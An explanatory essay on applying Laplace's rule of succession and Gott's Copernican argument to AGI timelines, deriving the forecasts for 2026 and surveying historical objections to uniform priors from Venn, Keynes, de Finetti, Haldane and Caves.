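# Laplace's Rule of Succession as an Argument about AI Timelines

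## The rule of succession and what it says about AI today

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt at something will succeed, based only on how many earlier attempts succeeded and how many failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced it in the eighteenth century, using the sunrise as his example, and forecasters have since used it to estimate when artificial intelligence will match human abilities. The argument is that researchers have tried and failed to build artificial general intelligence every year since 1956. If those failures are the only evidence, the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of success next year and a 50% chance of success within 71 years.

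The conclusion depends a good deal on what counts as success. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A program that matched a good engineer at a hundred times the salary would therefore not qualify. The software can be a collection of narrower programs that together cover all the tasks. Transformative AI, a related term, is defined by its effects instead of its abilities, as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could in principle meet either definition without meeting the other.

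The argument uses three terms from probability theory. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before counting the evidence in question. A trial is one unit of effort that might have produced AGI. In the simplest version of the argument, each calendar year is one trial. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Few people die at 95 because few live that long, but the hazard rate of death at that age is high because it counts only people who are still alive. Applied to AGI, the rule of succession estimates a hazard rate from a record that contains no successes.

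### Deriving the rule

The obvious estimate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, is zero for anything that nobody has invented yet, so it cannot forecast inventions. For AGI, it is 0 out of 70. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's study by the research institute Epoch AI, begins with this problem.

Laplace's solution separates the chance of success from a person's belief about that chance. Suppose every trial has the same chance p of succeeding, but nobody knows what p is. Before the first trial, the person has a uniform prior on p, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. Davidson notes that p is then as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.5 and 0.51 or between 0.9 and 0.91. The graph of this prior is a flat line at height 1 from p = 0 to p = 1.

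When a trial fails, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, multiplies the weight on each value of p by 1 − p, the chance of failure given that value. This factor is 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. After n failures, the weight on each value has been multiplied by (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 70, the value p = 0.01 keeps just under half of its original weight, p = 0.1 keeps less than a thousandth, and p = 0.5 keeps practically nothing.

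These weights no longer add up to 1. The area under the curve (1 − p)ⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), so multiplying by n + 1 restores the total, and the belief after n failures has the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this density:

(n + 1) × ∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) × 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

*Laplace's Rule of Succession* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies the same steps to a record that includes some successes and derives the general rule that, after s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For example, a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads 4 times in 30 flips has a 5/32 chance of landing heads on the next flip.

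Yudkowsky also gives a proof without calculus, based on a problem that Thomas Bayes posed. In the proof, someone rolls a billiard ball along a table and marks where it stops. Its distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the table's length, represents p. They then roll n more balls, and any ball that stops to the left of the mark counts as a success. If all n stop to the right, the table holds n + 1 balls, and the next ball is equally likely to take any of n + 2 places in the left-to-right order. Only the far-left place is a success, so the chance of success is 1/(n + 2).

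The rule also holds when p is not treated as a continuous quantity. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, proves a version that the philosopher C. D. Broad gave for a finite collection of items, where every possible make-up of the collection is equally likely at the start. After m draws that all turn out the same way, the chance that the next draw does too is (m + 1)/(m + 2), the same as in Laplace's version. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the formula follows directly from a uniform prior and independent trials with a common chance. Anyone who rejects the answer in a particular case therefore has to reject one of those assumptions.

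### One imagined success and one imagined failure

The flat line and the curves that replace it are all beta distributions. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its height at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its average is a/(a + b). Setting a and b both to 1 gives the uniform prior. Beta distributions are convenient because updating one only requires adding 1 to a for each success and 1 to b for each failure. After 70 failures, the uniform prior becomes the beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 71, whose average is 1/72.

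So the parameters act as counts of successes and failures, and the uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen one of each. Davidson calls these virtual observations and tentatively traces the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The rule of succession is then the obvious estimate, successes divided by attempts, with one imagined success and one imagined failure added to the record. The imagined success keeps the estimate above zero however long the failures go on. The estimate also depends on the size of that imagined success. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, starts from half a success and half a failure, and after 70 failures it gives 1/142, about half of Laplace's figure.

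### How long the wait may be

Most forecasts concern a span of years. After n failures the chance that the next trial also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does fail, the record stands at n + 1 failures, and the chance of yet another failure rises to (n + 2)/(n + 3). Multiplying t such fractions gives the chance of no success in the next t trials:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + t)/(n + t + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + t + 1)

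The terms in the middle cancel. The billiard table gives the same formula. The marked ball has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the leftmost of n + 1 balls, and a 1/(n + t + 1) chance of being the leftmost of n + t + 1. If it is still leftmost after n rolls, the chance that it remains so after t more is the second probability divided by the first.

The median wait is the value of t at which this chance falls to one half, which is t = n + 1. A run of failures therefore has roughly even odds of lasting as long again as it already has.

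The hazard rate in this model is 1/(n + 2), which falls with every failure even though p is assumed to be constant. Epoch AI distinguishes p from the probability of AGI next year, which reflects a belief about p. A longer run of failures is evidence that p was low all along, so the estimate of p falls.

### The figures for 2026

Epoch AI counts trials by subtracting 1956 from the current year, which makes 1957 the first trial. For 2021 that gave 65 failures and a 1/67 chance of AGI the following year. For 2026 it gives n = 70 failures, counting 2026 as a failure although the year isn't over. The chance of AGI within t years is then t/(71 + t).

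| By the end of | Years ahead | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1.4% (1/72) |
| 2036 | 10 | 12.3% |
| 2050 | 24 | 25.3% |
| 2097 | 71 | 50% |
| 2100 | 74 | 51.0% |
| 2665 | 639 | 90% |

Davidson did the same calculation with 64 failures and a 16-year horizon, and got a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. (The product printed in the study includes an extra fraction, but this doesn't change the rounded answer.) With 70 failures and a ten-year horizon, the figure for 2036 is now 12.3%. Most of the fall comes from the shorter horizon, since 64 failures and ten years would give 13.3%, and the six extra failures account for the last percentage point.

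Uncertainty about p makes the wait longer than the figure for next year might suggest. If p were known to be exactly 1/72, the odds would be even after about 50 years. But 1/72 is only an average, and after 70 failures half of the probability lies on values of p below 0.97%. This is why the median is 71 years and the last row of the table is so far off. The chance of still waiting after t years, 71/(71 + t), shrinks so slowly that its sum over all future years has no limit. The average wait is therefore infinite, so a forecaster who uses the rule can give a median date but not a mean one.

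The prior is uniform over p, the chance of success in each trial, and not over the number of years remaining. It therefore gives earlier dates more probability than later ones. Before any trial has taken place, the probability that the first success comes on the first trial is 1/2 (the feature to which Davidson objects), on the second 1/6, on the third 1/12 and on trial k 1/(k(k + 1)). After seventy failures, the probabilities still fall from year to year, but more slowly: 2027 gets 1.39%, and 2097 gets 0.35%, about a quarter as much. An even spread over the years remaining would also require a last possible year, and the rule has none. One could make some other quantity uniform, such as the fraction of the total wait that has already gone by, but that would be a separate argument and would need its own justification.

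### What the calculation assumes

The figures for 2026 rest on five assumptions.

- Failures count from a start date, 1956. The Dartmouth workshop of that year is the customary birthplace of AI research, and its proposal already aimed at machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. Davidson describes the start date as the point before which failure has little bearing on the chance of success afterwards. Other dates are defensible. Epoch AI mentions 1945, for the first digital computer, which would make n = 81 and next year's chance 1/83.

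- A trial is a calendar year, so a year in which a handful of people worked on AI weighs as much as a year in which many thousands did. Davidson also considers a year of one researcher's work, or a doubling of the computing power that goes into AI.

- The chance of success is constant. It was the same in 1957 as it will be in 2027, and for any given p the result of one year has no influence on the result of another.

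- The prior on p is uniform from 0 to 1. Before work began, therefore, a yearly chance of more than 50% was as likely as a yearly chance of less than 50%, and only 1% of the probability lay on values of p below 0.01. After 70 failures about 51% of it lies there.

- No other evidence counts. The estimate relies only on the number of years that people have spent trying and on the fact that they have not succeeded, as Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* states in its summary of the argument. Davidson imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and has received nothing since but annual updates. In the calendar-year version, each update need only report whether AGI exists yet. It would leave out what the AI systems of the day can do, how fast they are improving and how much money and effort their builders are spending on them.

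## The older dispute over uniform priors, from 1774 to the twentieth century

Laplace first stated the rule in a 1774 memoir about inferring causes from events, using an urn that holds white and black tickets in an unknown ratio. He applied it to the sunrise forty years later, in an essay for general readers that appeared in English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace 1902). The essay leads up to the rule with an urn of two balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again and gets white both times. Either both balls are white, which makes this result certain, or one is black, which gives it a chance of 1/4. Laplace treats the two cases as equally likely before the draws, so their probabilities afterwards are 4/5 and 1/5. The chance of a third white draw is then 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10. He then replaces the two cases with every value of p from 0 to 1, which gives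 the rule.

Laplace placed the start of recorded history 5,000 years back and counted 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise on every one. The rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Zabell traces the example back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would seem ridiculous. Richard Price, who published Bayes's work after Bayes died, answered Hume by imagining a man newly brought into the world who could judge only from the sun's returns.

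Laplace added a caveat that his critics usually leave out. He wrote that the odds are "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop it. Augustus De Morgan, the mathematician who spread Laplace's work in England, similarly called the rule's probabilities minima, which other knowledge could raise.

The caveat also applies to the figure of 1/72 for AGI. Laplace's observer has only counted sunrises, and the count would hardly matter if he learned that the Earth rotates. A forecaster who uses only the number of years since 1956 is in the same position, and anything she knows about what makes AI systems capable could outweigh the seventy years without AGI. De Morgan's minimum doesn't carry over, however, because knowledge of causes could put the chance of another year without AGI above or below 71/72. Knowing why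 the sun rises makes another sunrise more certain, but knowing the causes of a run can also show that it is about to end.

### Venn and Keynes

The English logician John Venn named the rule in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, and attacked it there. His main target was De Morgan. Venn argued that repetition alone is no reason to expect more of the same, and that past successes sometimes make another success less likely.

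The same can happen with failures. Suppose a person has left a key in one of ten drawers and finds the first seven empty. The chance that the key is in the next drawer is 1/3, up from 1/10 at the start, whereas Laplace's rule gives 1/9 after seven failures. If AI research resembles a search through a limited number of approaches, each failure raises the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

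Venn also asked what it means for an event to happen again. William Stanley Jevons, who had studied under De Morgan, imagined someone seeing a shark for the first time, accompanied by a pilot fish. By the rule, the odds are 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked whether the fish had to swim in front of the shark, and whether the ocean, the season and the species of shark mattered. Anyone using the rule has to settle such questions before counting trials. For AI, the corresponding choices are to start in 1956 and to count each calendar year as a trial.

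The economist John Maynard Keynes criticised the rule's uniform prior in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The prior rests on the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable when a person knows no reason to favour any of them. The rule therefore gives every event a probability of 1/2 before the first trial. Jevons had defended assigning 1/2 with the proposition "a platythliptic coefficient is positive", whose adjective nobody understands. Keynes replied that the reader still knows something about coefficients and about being positive. He asked whether a person who knows no Arabic should give even odds to every statement in Arabic.

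Zabell thinks this defeats any appeal to complete ignorance, because anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. AGI is a clear example, since its definition mentions human workers, their tasks and their cost, and anyone who understands it knows a good deal about how hard those tasks are.

### Which quantity is uniform

The principle of indifference also gives different answers depending on how we describe the same unknown. For a given p, the chance that two trials in a row both succeed is p². A person who knows nothing about p knows nothing about p² either, but the two can't both have a uniform prior. A uniform prior on p gives a 50% chance that p is below 0.5, while a uniform prior on p² gives only a 25% chance. After 70 failures, a uniform prior on p² gives a 2/73 chance of success on the next trial, almost twice Laplace's figure.

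A uniform prior on the logarithm of p moves the estimate the other way. It makes a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as probable as a value between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which suits someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of p. But log p has no lower limit, so the forecaster has to choose a smallest value for p, and the answer depends on that choice. After 70 failures, the chance of success is 1/163 if the smallest value is 1 in 1,000, and 1/638 if it is 1 in a million.

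Zabell reports that George Boole in 1854 and Johannes von Kries in 1886 made the most telling criticisms of the principle of indifference. Von Kries and others retreated to a weaker principle, on which alternatives are equally probable when a person's knowledge about them is symmetrical. Zabell considers only a still weaker version satisfactory, on which alternatives are equally probable when a person judges them to be. On this view, a forecaster who uses the uniform prior for AGI has made a judgement about p and has to defend it.

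### De Finetti's exchangeability

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rebuilt the argument without the principle of indifference. He based it on exchangeability, an idea the philosopher W. E. Johnson had used in 1924. Trials are exchangeable for a person if the probability they assign to any series of results depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of trials exchangeable must assign the same probabilities as someone who believes in a constant but unknown p and has some prior on it.

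This explains when past trials bear on the next one. Laplace had already written that if someone changes the coin before each throw, the earlier throws give no information about the later ones. The philosopher of science John D. Norton notes that the sunrise calculation likewise had to assume that sunrises are independent of one another.

Sunrises are not exchangeable. Zabell points out that most people would think it improbable that the sun will rise tomorrow but not the day after, and far more improbable that it will fail to rise tomorrow but rise the day after. Inventions have a similar problem, since a year with AGI is unlikely to precede a year without it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by counting only the years up to the first success, but she must still assume that the yearly chance is constant.

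Even for someone who accepts exchangeability, the figure of 1/72 doesn't follow. De Finetti's article of 1937 gives a general rule of succession, which for 70 failures and no successes reduces to:

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(1 + 71 × w₀/w₁)

Here w₀ is the probability the person assigned, before the first trial, to seeing no successes in 71 trials, and w₁ is the probability she assigned to seeing exactly one. If the two are equal, the answer is Laplace's 1/72. If she thought no successes twice as likely as one, the answer is 1/143. If she thought no successes a tenth as likely as one, the answer is about 12%.

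The formula also applies to the search for the key, with 8 replacing 71 after seven empty drawers. The key had an 8/10 chance of being in the first eight drawers and a 2/10 chance of being in the last two, so the formula gives a 1/3 chance that it is in the eighth. The drawers are exchangeable, but de Finetti's theorem about endless series doesn't apply because this series stops at ten and contains exactly one success.

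### Whether success is possible at all

The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended the uniform prior as suited to a person who already knows that both success and failure are possible. In his account, a person who doesn't know this would start from the Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, which contains no imagined successes or failures. Seeing one success and one failure would then bring that person to the uniform prior.

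*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains a related idea of Price's. He thought that the first observation of an event shows only that it can happen, and that the calculation begins with the second. Nobody has observed AGI yet, so the belief that it is possible has to rest on other evidence, such as the fact that human brains already do the tasks in question.

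The uniform prior puts zero probability on p being exactly 0, so under the rule AGI is certain to arrive eventually, not merely possible.

For sunrises, the same feature implies that the sun will certainly fail to rise one day. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls this the confirmation problem. Keynes mentioned a German philosopher, Bobeck, who had calculated that the sun has at most a 2/3 chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years. Zabell puts the correct figure at 0.56. De Morgan at first accepted that the sun must eventually fail to rise, because he held that no finite experience can make a permanent law probable. Zabell replies that a prior of zero is not neutral, since it expresses certainty that the law is false.

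Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932. He gave the law its own prior probability and spread the rest uniformly over p. Wagenmakers and colleagues call the result Haldane's rule of succession, which is different from the Haldane prior. In their standard version, the law starts with a probability of 1/2. For AGI, the law would be that every trial fails. Seventy failures in a row are certain if the law is true and have a probability of 1/71 under the uniform prior, so observing them multiplies the odds in favour of the law by 71. The law's probability rises from 1/2 to 71/72, and the chance of AGI next year falls to 1/72 × 1/72, or 1 in 5,184.

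Few people who forecast AGI would start with even odds that it will never come, but smaller doubts also affect the forecast. After 70 failures, a forecaster who started with a 10% probability of "never" gives AGI a 1/640 chance of arriving next year, and one who started with 1% gives it a 1/124 chance. The second forecaster's probability of "never" has risen to 42%.

### Three priors for ignorance after 70 failures

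Statisticians who want a prior that expresses ignorance often use the uniform prior, the Haldane prior or the Jeffreys prior, all of which are beta distributions. Harold Jeffreys proposed the last of these. His method for constructing it answers the problem of parametrisation, because it gives the same forecasts whether it is applied to p, p² or log p. The resulting curve for p is higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle.

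| Prior | Imagined successes and failures | Success on the next trial | Success within ten trials | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (uniform) | 1 and 1 | 1/72 | 12.3% | 71 trials |
| Jeffreys | ½ and ½ | 1/142 | 6.4% | about 211 trials |
| Haldane | 0 and 0 | no usable answer | no usable answer | no usable answer |

The Haldane prior fails here because it is improper, meaning that the total area under its curve is infinite. Its height at p is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which makes it uniform over the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Updating on at least one success and one failure produces an ordinary distribution, but after seventy failures and no success, the area near p = 0 is still infinite. The usual formula for the average then gives 0/70, the zero that Laplace's rule was meant to avoid. A forecaster can exclude values of p below some limit, but the answer then depends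 on the limit, as it did for log p.

The calculation with the Jeffreys prior is as respectable as Laplace's, but being unaffected by a change of parameter doesn't make the prior correct about AI research. It would give the same 1/142 for any other project with 70 failures, however easy or hard the project looked at the start.

### A recent case against the uniform prior

*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes three objections to a uniform prior on p. The prior gives the interval from 0 to 0.0001 the same probability as the interval from 0.3456 to 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed and hardly any have a chance of success near 0.3456. It assigns zero probability to processes that always succeed or always fail, which are among the simplest. It also assigns zero probability to simple fractions such as 1/2 or 5/6. Yudkowsky makes a point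 similar to the second objection, arguing that even in Laplace's time, "always rises" and "never rises" deserved special weight as hypotheses about the sun.

The post proposes a mixture of priors instead. By default, it puts 30% of the probability on a bell curve over the logarithm of the odds, 30% on simple fractions, 30% on the uniform prior, and 5% each on p = 0 and p = 1. These weights come from the author's intuition about which processes are common. After 70 failures, the mixture gives a roughly 0.3% chance of success on the next trial, about a fifth of Laplace's figure, and puts almost half of the probability on p = 0.

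A commenter replied that the choice of prior matters little in practice, since repeated trials of the same kind soon outweigh any diffuse prior. The author agreed about records of more than 1,000 trials but not about short ones. After 12 successes in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 13/14, or about 93%, for another success, while the mixture gives about 98%. The gap is much larger for forecasts far beyond the record, such as a quadrillion further successes.

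Both of them overestimate how much a long record with no successes reduces the influence of the prior. After 1,000 failures, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/1,002 chance of success, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 1/2,002. The absolute difference is tiny, but the first estimate is still about twice the second and will remain so however many more failures follow, which keeps the expected dates correspondingly far apart.

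If a forecaster treats the years as an endless exchangeable series, another failure can never raise her estimate of the chance of success, whatever her prior. But the size of that estimate depends on the prior, and if she knows nothing about the problem, she has no reason to start from one imagined success rather than half of one or a fiftieth. To choose, she needs evidence about how often similar projects succeed, or about how hard the problem looked when work on it began.

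## Judging time remaining from time elapsed: Gott's argument of 1993

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how much longer a process will continue, using only its age and the assumption that the forecaster has come across it at an ordinary moment. He thought of the argument in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and published it in *Nature* in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

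In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) explains that he was visiting the Wall on holiday, not to see it go up or come down, so he assumed his visit fell at a random point in its life. That gave him a 50% chance of seeing it during the middle half of its life. At the start of that period, the Wall's future is three times as long as its past, and at the end it is a third as long. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

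Gott bases the assumption on the Copernican principle, the idea that an observer's position is unlikely to be special. He argues that the principle works in astronomy because there are by definition few special places and many ordinary ones, and he extends it from places to moments in time.

The general formula takes one step. Let T be the age of the process and D its total duration, which nobody knows yet. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction T/D is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least t more years if D is at least T + t, which means that the fraction elapsed is at most T/(T + t). So:

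chance of lasting at least t more years = T/(T + t)

AI research was 70 years old in 2026. The formula gives it an even chance of continuing for another 70 years without AGI, and a 12.5% chance of ending within ten. Gott usually states a 95% range for the time remaining, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which for AI research is 1.8 to 2,730 years.

Strictly, these figures apply to the end of the search for AGI, whatever ends it. A reader made this point about *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, a 2015 LessWrong post discussed below. Researchers might succeed, give up, or be stopped by a catastrophe. To read 12.5% as the chance of AGI, a forecaster has to assume that only success will end the search.

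### The same formula from an unknown hazard rate

Gott's formula also follows from an argument that says nothing about random moments. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate λ, so that the chance of no AGI in T years is e^(−λT). Nobody knows λ, and the forecaster gives equal weight to equal intervals of it, from zero upwards. This prior is improper, but after T years without AGI the belief about λ has the density T × e^(−λT), whose total is 1. Averaging the chance of t more years without AGI over this density gives:

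∫₀^∞ T × e^(−λT) × e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

Laplace's formula for the same wait, (n + 1)/(n + t + 1), is the same as Gott's except that it has n + 1 in place of T, because Laplace's rule counts whole years. If a forecaster counted the same 70 years in days, Laplace's rule would also give 12.5% for the next ten years. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil based their own version of the rule on the principle that the forecast should not depend on the unit of time.

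As in Laplace's rule, the age of AI research matters only as evidence about the rate, and the date on which the forecaster happened to look is irrelevant.

### Time remaining is not uniform

Gott's rule gives the total duration D a density of T/D² for every D greater than the current age T, so doubling D divides the density by four. Like Laplace's rule, it therefore does not put a uniform prior on the time remaining, and its yearly probabilities fall almost exactly as Laplace's do. The hazard rate also falls, because it is always one divided by the current age. It is 1/70 now and would be 1/140 after another 70 years.

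Gott's rule makes AGI more likely to arrive in the earlier of the remaining years than in the later ones. Sixty-two years after the Dartmouth workshop, it gives even odds of AGI within the next 62 years, with a 1.6% chance in the first of those years and about 0.4% in the last. In *greatest lower bound for agi*, a LessWrong thread written at that point, one writer divided the 50% by 62 to get a yearly probability of 0.81%, which is the average over the period.

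A prior that really is uniform over the years remaining behaves differently. If the last possible year is M years from now, the chance of AGI within t years is t/M, however long research has already gone on. The hazard rate also rises over time. If M is 100, it is 1% in the first year, 2% after 50 years and 100% in the final year. Without a last possible year, the prior gives no usable forecast, because the probability of AGI within any finite period shrinks towards zero as M grows.

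A forecaster could avoid the rising hazard by setting a new 100-year limit every January. But she would then discard her old forecast instead of updating it, and the probability she assigns to the year ahead would stay at 1%.

The prior could also be uniform over other quantities. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, considers one that is uniform over the total duration up to some maximum. After 70 years without AGI, only longer durations remain possible, and they are still equally probable, so the prior on the years remaining is uniform up to a limit that shrinks every year. A prior uniform over the logarithm of the total duration is also possible but, like one uniform over the logarithm of p, it needs a limit, here a maximum duration L. The chance of AGI within t years is then ln((T + t)/T) / ln(L/T).

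| What is uniform | AGI within 10 years, after 70 without it | Median wait | Hazard rate during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in each year (Laplace) | 12.3% | 71 years | falls |
| Fraction elapsed, or constant hazard rate (Gott) | 12.5% | 70 years | falls |
| Years remaining, up to 100 | 10% | 50 years | rises |
| Years remaining, up to 1,000 | 1% | 500 years | rises |
| Total duration, up to 200 years | 7.7% | 65 years | rises |
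| Logarithm of total duration, up to 200 years | 12.7% | 48 years | falls for about 4 years, then rises |
| Logarithm of total duration, up to 1,000 years | 5.0% | 195 years | falls for about 298 years, then rises |

Laplace's and Gott's rules agree because they make nearly the same assumption. The 12.7% in the sixth row is close to their figures only because of the 200-year limit. The limit largely determines the figures in the last five rows, and nothing in the record of the past 70 years helps a forecaster choose it. Laplace's and Gott's rules have the advantage of needing no limit, but they avoid it by giving a lot of probability to early dates.

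### Caves's criticism

Gott applied his formula to the Soviet Union, Stonehenge, Christianity, Broadway shows and the human species. The physicist Carlton Caves objected that no rule could be so general. His paper *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) tests the rule on cases where the answer is known. Under the rule, a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday has an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. If a prisoner knows that a 30-minute timer has run for 20 minutes, he has ten minutes left, but the rule gives a two-thirds chance that he has longer.

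His third case, an atom that decays at a known constant rate, is closer to the argument about AGI. If such atoms last 20 minutes on average, one that has already lasted 15 minutes has a 5% chance of lasting another hour, the same as a new one. Gott's rule gives it 20%. When the rate is known, the atom's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Likewise, 70 years without AGI wouldn't help someone who already knew the yearly chance of success predict when it will arrive. Gott accepted that his rule doesn't apply when the decay rate is known, and said it applies when the rate is unknown.

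Caves also found a mistake in the reasoning about random moments. Suppose that processes lasting 100 years and processes lasting 200 years are equally common. A visitor who arrives at a random time is twice as likely to find a given 200-year process under way as a given 100-year one. But a 200-year process that she finds under way is only half as likely to be in its seventieth year. The two effects cancel, so learning that a process is in its seventieth year does not change the odds that it will last 100 years rather than 200. Gott's argument includes only the second effect. Bostrom reports that he made the same objection in 1997.

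Caves therefore argues that, once the age is known, one should take one's prior beliefs about the total duration, rule out durations shorter than that age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. In a second paper with almost the same title, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) concludes that Gott's rule holds for a process of known age only if the prior density of the total duration D was proportional to 1/D². He thinks this prior is reasonable when a person cannot identify a typical time scale for the process.

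A uniform prior on a constant hazard rate implies exactly this density, since the average of λ × e^(−λD) over all values of λ is proportional to 1/D². So correcting Gott's argument leads back to Laplace's. Assuming that we observe at a random moment adds no support to the 12.5% figure, which depends on the uniform prior and is open to all the objections that Keynes, von Kries and others made to that prior.

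Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies to Caves with a problem from Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town steps onto a tram numbered 100 and wants to estimate how many trams the town has. Jeffreys used a prior uniform in the logarithm of the number of trams and found an even chance that there are 200 or more. In this problem, Caves's correction would be that a person is more likely to live in a large town than in a small one. Gott agrees that this matters if the traveller has records of town sizes. But if the traveller doesn't know the typical size, Gott says, the correction leaves the form of the vague prior unchanged, and the original answer stands.

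Gott and Caves disagree less than their exchange suggests. Caves's analysis gives Gott's rule if the logarithmic prior describes the processes that people find under way, rather than all the processes that ever occur. They disagree about which of these a prior expressing ignorance should describe, and probability theory can't settle that. Both accept that the rule works best when nobody knows how long such things usually last. Gott wrote in 1997 that it is most useful where no actuarial data exist.

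Gott also mentions an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, who defend his approach. An astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, and a clock beside each one shows how long it has been erupting. It seems right to expect a geyser that has run for ten minutes to stop sooner than one that has run for ten years, but an unknown hazard rate explains that judgement just as well as a random arrival does.

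### Dogs, plays and baseball teams

To find out whether Gott believed his own figures, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his physics department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so by his rule the six bets would have earned him $3,000 on average. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) reports Gott's answer, "I don't do bets", and his objection that the rule works for a dog picked at random from the sample. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

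Gott is right that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and he expected his 95% ranges to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. But a forecast for AGI concerns one project of known age, just as each of Caves's bets concerned one dog of known age. A rule that is right on average over a mixed group can still be wrong for some of its members.

The same applies to Gott's other tests. He recorded the ages of all 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% range. Of 313 heads of state and government in power that day, he counted 295 successes, 17 failures and one undecided case. These results confirm that one date falls at many different points in the lives of different processes, which Caves never denied. The ranges are also so wide that outcomes easily fall within them, and Caves remarks that anyone could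 have written them down without any analysis.

Extra knowledge can narrow the forecast a great deal, as one of Gott's examples shows. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the paper appeared, so Gott's formula gave a range of 3 to 4,953 further days. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit on terms and the chances of re-election, death and removal narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days later, which was within all three ranges, but the third would have been the most useful to someone planning for the end of his presidency.

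Knowledge of this kind can also move the estimate towards an early end. In 1996 the science writer James Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917, would next win it. Gott gave a 95% chance that they would win after the next two years but before 5077 (Glanz 2000, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*). Like AGI, this was a long wait for a success. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave the team a 10% chance of winning by 2005, whereas equal chances for all major-league teams would have given 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One victory can't show which figure was better, and Caves doesn't claim that equal chances are the right model. But anyone who knew that about 30 teams compete for one title each year had a reason to ignore most of the years since 1917.

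Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) offered bets in the other direction, including one that the World Wide Web would survive until around 2025. The web was then about 15 years old, so Gott's rule gave it a less than even chance of lasting that long. The bet would have won. People could see in 2007 how many businesses and governments depended on the web, and that was better evidence than its age.

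Whether Gott's argument applies to AI research depends on whether anyone has knowledge of this kind. Nobody has watched another civilisation try to build AGI, so there are no actuarial data in the strict sense, and Gott could fairly say that his argument applies. But people have finished many other difficult research projects, and how long those took may be relevant. Caves adds that current information about a particular case, such as a play's accounts or a magazine's subscriptions, usually predicts its future better than its age does.

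### Whether forecasters see AI research at a random moment

Gott names cases where the moment of observation isn't random. A guest at a wedding can't use the formula to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to see it begin. Similarly, many people ask when AGI will arrive because of something AI systems have recently done. If public interest grows as AGI comes closer, the question comes up most often near the end of the wait. But interest also rose and collapsed in earlier decades, so a surge doesn't reliably show that AGI is near.

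Some writers try to account for this by counting observers instead of years. When Davidson posted the introduction to his Open Philanthropy study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that far more people are interested in the timing of AI towards the end of the period than at the start, so a random member of that group should expect to be near the end. The reader added that if the group grows exponentially, its median member lives only one doubling time before AGI.

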